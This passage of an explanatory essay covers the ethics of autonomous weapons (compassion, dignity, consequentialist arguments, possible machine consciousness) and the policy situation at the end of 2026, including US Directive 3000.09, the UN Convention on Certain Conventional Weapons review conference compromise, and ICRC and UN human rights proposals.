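Human Rights Watch objects that machines cannot feel compassion and do not understand the value of a human life. In KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), Hinds calls leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm a moral red line and says that better technology cannot fix the problem.

Sharp answers that the law requires soldiers to avoid unnecessary suffering but does not require them to feel anything, and that being human does not guarantee humane conduct. A prisoner shot in revenge does not die with more dignity because his killer had emotions. Defenders of autonomous weapons can add that artillery shells do not respect anyone either. The usual response is that a person decides where to fire a shell, while an autonomous weapon selects its victims after people have made their last decision.

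The disagreement is about how much results matter. Suppose a well-tested weapon killed half as many civilians as human soldiers would in the same battles. Arkin would say armies ought to use it. Someone who puts dignity above everything else would have to refuse it and accept the additional deaths. No such weapon is known to exist, so critics can also object on practical grounds, and most do.

Brain-like hardware could bear on this objection only if compassion requires consciousness and consciousness requires something like a living brain. A suitable machine might then really feel compassion, though Sharp does not claim this for neuromorphic chips. Such a machine could presumably suffer too, so an army might have to protect it as it protects its soldiers, and Sparrow asks whether it should have rights under the Geneva Conventions.

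### Policy at the end of 2026

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. Its main policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, defines one as a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention after someone activates it. The January 2023 version requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, realistic testing, and a review by senior officials for most such weapons. It does not require a person to approve each attack, and it sets no conditions on chips or architecture.

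In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons because it did not consider the models reliable enough. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

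The convention's review conference met from 16 to 20 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating new rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The United States instead proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. Ukraine, which has more experience of these weapons than almost any other country, was among those that supported or would accept a protocol (LB.ua, 2026, *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН*).

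Early on 21 November, the delegates agreed on a compromise. A group of government experts has two years to draw up an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Campaigners were less impressed, and one called the deal a "nothing burger". If the talks fail, the countries that want a treaty could negotiate one on their own, as others did for landmines in the 1990s. It would not bind the states that stayed out, which would probably include the main producers.

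The ICRC wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people directly or have unpredictable effects. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, would also ban systems that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. A ban on weapons that target people would apply regardless of their hardware. Türk's standard would be hard for any large neural network to meet, and hardest for a weapon that kept learning after it was inspected, which is the kind Sharp recommends.
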